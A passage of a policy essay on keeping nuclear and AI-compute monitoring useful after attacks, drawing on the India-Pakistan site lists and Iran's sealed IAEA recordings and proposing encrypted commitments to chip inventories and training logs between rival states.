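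The only public lists are from 1999. They gave each position in degrees and minutes, without seconds, so rounding alone could put a site about 1 km from the stated point. The point did not have to be exactly at the site either. Mehmood calculates that a listed site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 km. The larger circle covers about 113 square kilometres, roughly three-quarters of the area of Washington, DC. For some sensitive sites, the lists gave only the position of a nearby town.

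Neither government can check whether the other's list is complete, and each has questioned it, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. The agreement requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and mentions no exceptions, so Mehmood's argument that leaving out a site does not break it is a generous reading. The ban on attacks covers every nuclear facility, listed or not, but an air force can't deliberately avoid a site it doesn't know about. Sarkar's *India 'did not know about' Punjab nuclear installation* (2025) reports that in May 2025 India denied hitting an alleged nuclear site at Kirana Hills in Pakistan and said it had not known of one there.

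Critics say that nuclear deterrence protects these sites and the agreement is only symbolic. Mehmood replies that both armed forces presumably program the listed coordinates into their weapons as places to avoid, but this is a guess about secret war plans. No listed site has yet been attacked, so nobody knows whether the exchange would continue after an attack. The agreement does show that two governments can keep up a narrow exchange that takes little effort when they have stopped talking about almost everything else.

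### Iran's sealed recordings

In February 2021, Iran and the IAEA made an arrangement meant to preserve much more. Iran was about to end the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, but it agreed to up to three more months of what the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) called "necessary" monitoring. Cameras and other instruments kept recording, but Iran held the recordings. According to The Iran Primer, Iran said it would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions and would otherwise delete them.

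Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months. Under terms agreed in September 2021, they could replace the storage media, which stayed in Iran under both an Iranian seal and an agency seal. The agency couldn't watch the recordings, and Iran couldn't open them without breaking the agency's seal.

The arrangement outlasted its deadlines. An extension expired on 24 June 2021 without a reply from Iran, but most of the cameras kept running for almost another year. Although the United States did not lift the sanctions, Iran had still not deleted the recordings by September 2022.

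It worked less well after sabotage. Euronews (2021) reported that Iran did not return the storage medium from the camera destroyed at the Karaj centrifuge workshop in June 2021. Iran said that the workshop's equipment was part of a security and judicial investigation. The IAEA reported that Iran turned inspectors away when they arrived on 26 September to install new cameras. An AI power investigating a sabotaged data center could use the same argument to keep the monitoring devices and their recordings.

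Even with the gap at Karaj, the agency thought the recordings could help it test any account Iran later gave of its centrifuge production. Iran had the equipment removed in June 2022. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a report from that month, estimated that the agency could cope with an interruption of no more than three to four weeks. Twelve weeks later, the IAEA warned that it would struggle to confirm Iran's centrifuge numbers even if Iran supplied every recording and document.

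So the agency could tolerate waiting more than a year to see the recordings, but not a few weeks without recording. After an attack, giving up live access may therefore be worthwhile if that keeps the cameras running.

### Five ways to limit the risk

A host could report less about where things are. This would help protect uranium that it can move between tunnels, but large data centers are easy to find, so blurring their coordinates would achieve little. It would make more sense to report a site's total number of chips without saying which hall was training the most important model. For chips that a state might move, Scher and Thiergart describe a check that reveals only a rough location. A chip answers signals from servers around the world, and each server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the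 server sending its signal, the chip must be less than 1,000 km away. But if the host can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, it can answer from somewhere else.

The host could also choose inspectors from countries it trusts. Iran has already used its right to object to individual inspectors. Replacing inspectors does not change who reads their reports, though, and the United States would still have a seat on the IAEA's board. Different inspectors also would not have stopped the United States from hiding antennas in UNSCOM's equipment without UNSCOM's knowledge.

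Another possibility is to give a neutral country an encrypted copy of the recordings. It is hard to decide who should hold the key. If the files can't be opened without the host, the host can block their release for ever, but if the inspectorate and the neutral country can open them together, an attacker needs to infiltrate only those two. If the attacker had a one in ten chance of getting each one's part of the key, it would have a 1 per cent chance of getting both, provided the two breaches were independent. That is doubtful if both use the same security supplier. A compromise would be to require the host's consent for the first year only. By the end of that year, the host would have had time to move anything whose location the files revealed, but the files would still show what had happened before.

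Inspectors could return to damaged sites in stages. Iran's draft of August 2025 had stages but set no date for access to the damaged sites, and the Cairo agreement that followed never got inspectors into one. A better plan would set a date for each stage and start with steps that reveal least about targets:

- The host lets inspectors seal the entrances to damaged buildings and tunnels.
- It gives a neutral country an encrypted inventory.
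- Inspectors enter damaged buildings that the host says are empty.
- They measure the surviving material or equipment.

The host could still stop before the last stage, so most of any reward, such as sanctions relief, should come after it.

Finally, an agreement could require the parties to meet within a few days of an attack. Pakistan wanted the 1988 agreement to provide for regular contacts, but India feared that Pakistan would use them to introduce mutual inspections, and Pakistan gave way. Mehmood now proposes a joint commission to settle questions such as whether unlisted sites are legitimate targets. A duty to meet is easy to break, as Russia showed when it called off the New START commission's meeting in 2022. But meeting takes little effort, and after suspected sabotage it would give the victim a chance to question its rival before switching off the monitors.

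### Encrypted commitments for AI

An AI power could fix a record of its chips and training runs today without showing it to anyone until later. It would use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The host writes the record, adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short code:

code = hash(record, random number)

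The host gives its rival only the code. When the host later reveals the record and the random number, the rival repeats the calculation. If the host has changed even one chip's serial number, the codes will not match. The random number prevents the rival from guessing the record. Without it, a rival could quickly try every possible answer if the record contained only the number of chips in a hall that could hold 100,000.

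The host can also make a code for each chip, combine the codes in pairs, and keep combining the results until a single code covers the whole inventory. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the host reveal one chip's entry while keeping the others secret. For an inventory of 100,000 chips, the host would reveal 17 intermediate codes with each entry. Inspectors checking a random sample of 230 chips would see only those chips' entries.

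For training runs, the host could send its rival a code each day that commits it to a log of what its chips had done, including codes for any models it had saved. If the host shut inspectors out for six months but kept sending the daily codes, the rival would have about 180 of them. When the host opened the logs, the rival could compare them with its own satellite images and chip sales records. The host would have committed to each day's log without knowing what the rival had seen, so a false account would be harder to keep consistent with that evidence.

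The host can commit to a false record by leaving out a hall or inventing a training run before it calculates the code. Most of the difficulty is in checking the record, as shown in the table, which draws on Scher and Thiergart and on Baker and colleagues.

| Step | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Making and exchanging codes | Ordinary computers | Usable now |
| Counting the listed chips | Inspectors in the halls | Usable now, if the host agrees |
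| Checking a chip's rough location remotely | A chip or added processor that protects its key | Needs better chip security |
| Checking that logs match what the chips did | Secure chips or tamper-proof monitoring devices | Needs substantial research |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | A data center that both sides trust | Still needs to be built and secured |

Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. That is a sensible defence against a dishonest host, but a nearby explosion might also trigger it.

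### Three ways to fail

Each design has to address three problems: the host can destroy the equipment, an attacker can obtain the data, and nobody enforces a promise not to attack.

| Design | Host destroys the equipment | Attacker obtains the data | Attack happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague location lists | Old lists remain | Learns little | Lists age as the host moves things |
| Agreed inspectors | They can see less | May learn where to strike | They leave for safety |
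| Recordings held by the host | Evidence may be lost | Learns a lot if it opens them | Recordings may burn |
| Encrypted copies abroad | Past evidence remains, but new recording stops | Learns a lot if it has the key | Past evidence remains |
| Staged return | Later stages have less to check | Learns more at each stage | Stages start again |
| Automatic talks | Talks can continue | Learns only what the host says | The host may refuse to attend |
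| Encrypted commitments | Codes remain, but the host may lose the records | Learns almost nothing until the host opens them | Codes remain |

Encrypted commitments are most useful when the attacker obtains the data, but they also survive a bombing well. A list of 100,000 chips would be only a few megabytes, so the host could keep copies in many places and would have little excuse for losing them all. Copies held abroad protect better against a host that destroys evidence, but the host must trust someone else with the key.

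None of the designs enforces a promise not to attack. India and Pakistan can each answer a raid with a similar one, and *Risky Business* adds that both fear radioactive fallout on their own territory. Iran had no comparable way to deter the United States. The United States and China could each strike the other's data centers, which might encourage restraint, but bombing a data center would not spread fallout. Sabotage would be harder to deter than bombing because the victim might not be able to prove who did it. Mehmood suggests that India and Pakistan explicitly ban cyberattacks on nuclear sites, and an agreement on data centers would need a similar ban from the start.

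### Is a weaker record worth having?

The main objection to these designs is that a state can make its disclosures safe by making them useless. Akhtar and Neog acknowledge that nobody can tell how well the Indian and Pakistani lists work in practice, because nobody can check them. The lists are still useful because their purpose is to identify places not to attack, and each country already knows that the other has nuclear weapons. But a rival that wants to know whether a bombed programme is recovering needs an answer now. 180 unopened codes would barely reduce its suspicion, and probably wouldn't stop it from attacking if it was already close to doing so.

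Partial records are more useful once the host is ready to cooperate. Unlike UNSCOM in Iraq, inspectors who returned to an AI power after six months could start by testing a dated account of every chip and training run, instead of relying on whatever the host chose to write after the crisis. They would still need access, and if the host never reopened, the records could be as useless as Iran's recordings have been so far.

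An attacked state would therefore need to combine commitments with something its rival could check immediately, such as visits to undamaged commercial data centers. The commitments don't require a treaty, so the United States and China could start exchanging codes for their chip inventories while they are still arguing about whether to allow inspections. If they ever agreed to allow them, each could then ask for the other's dated record.
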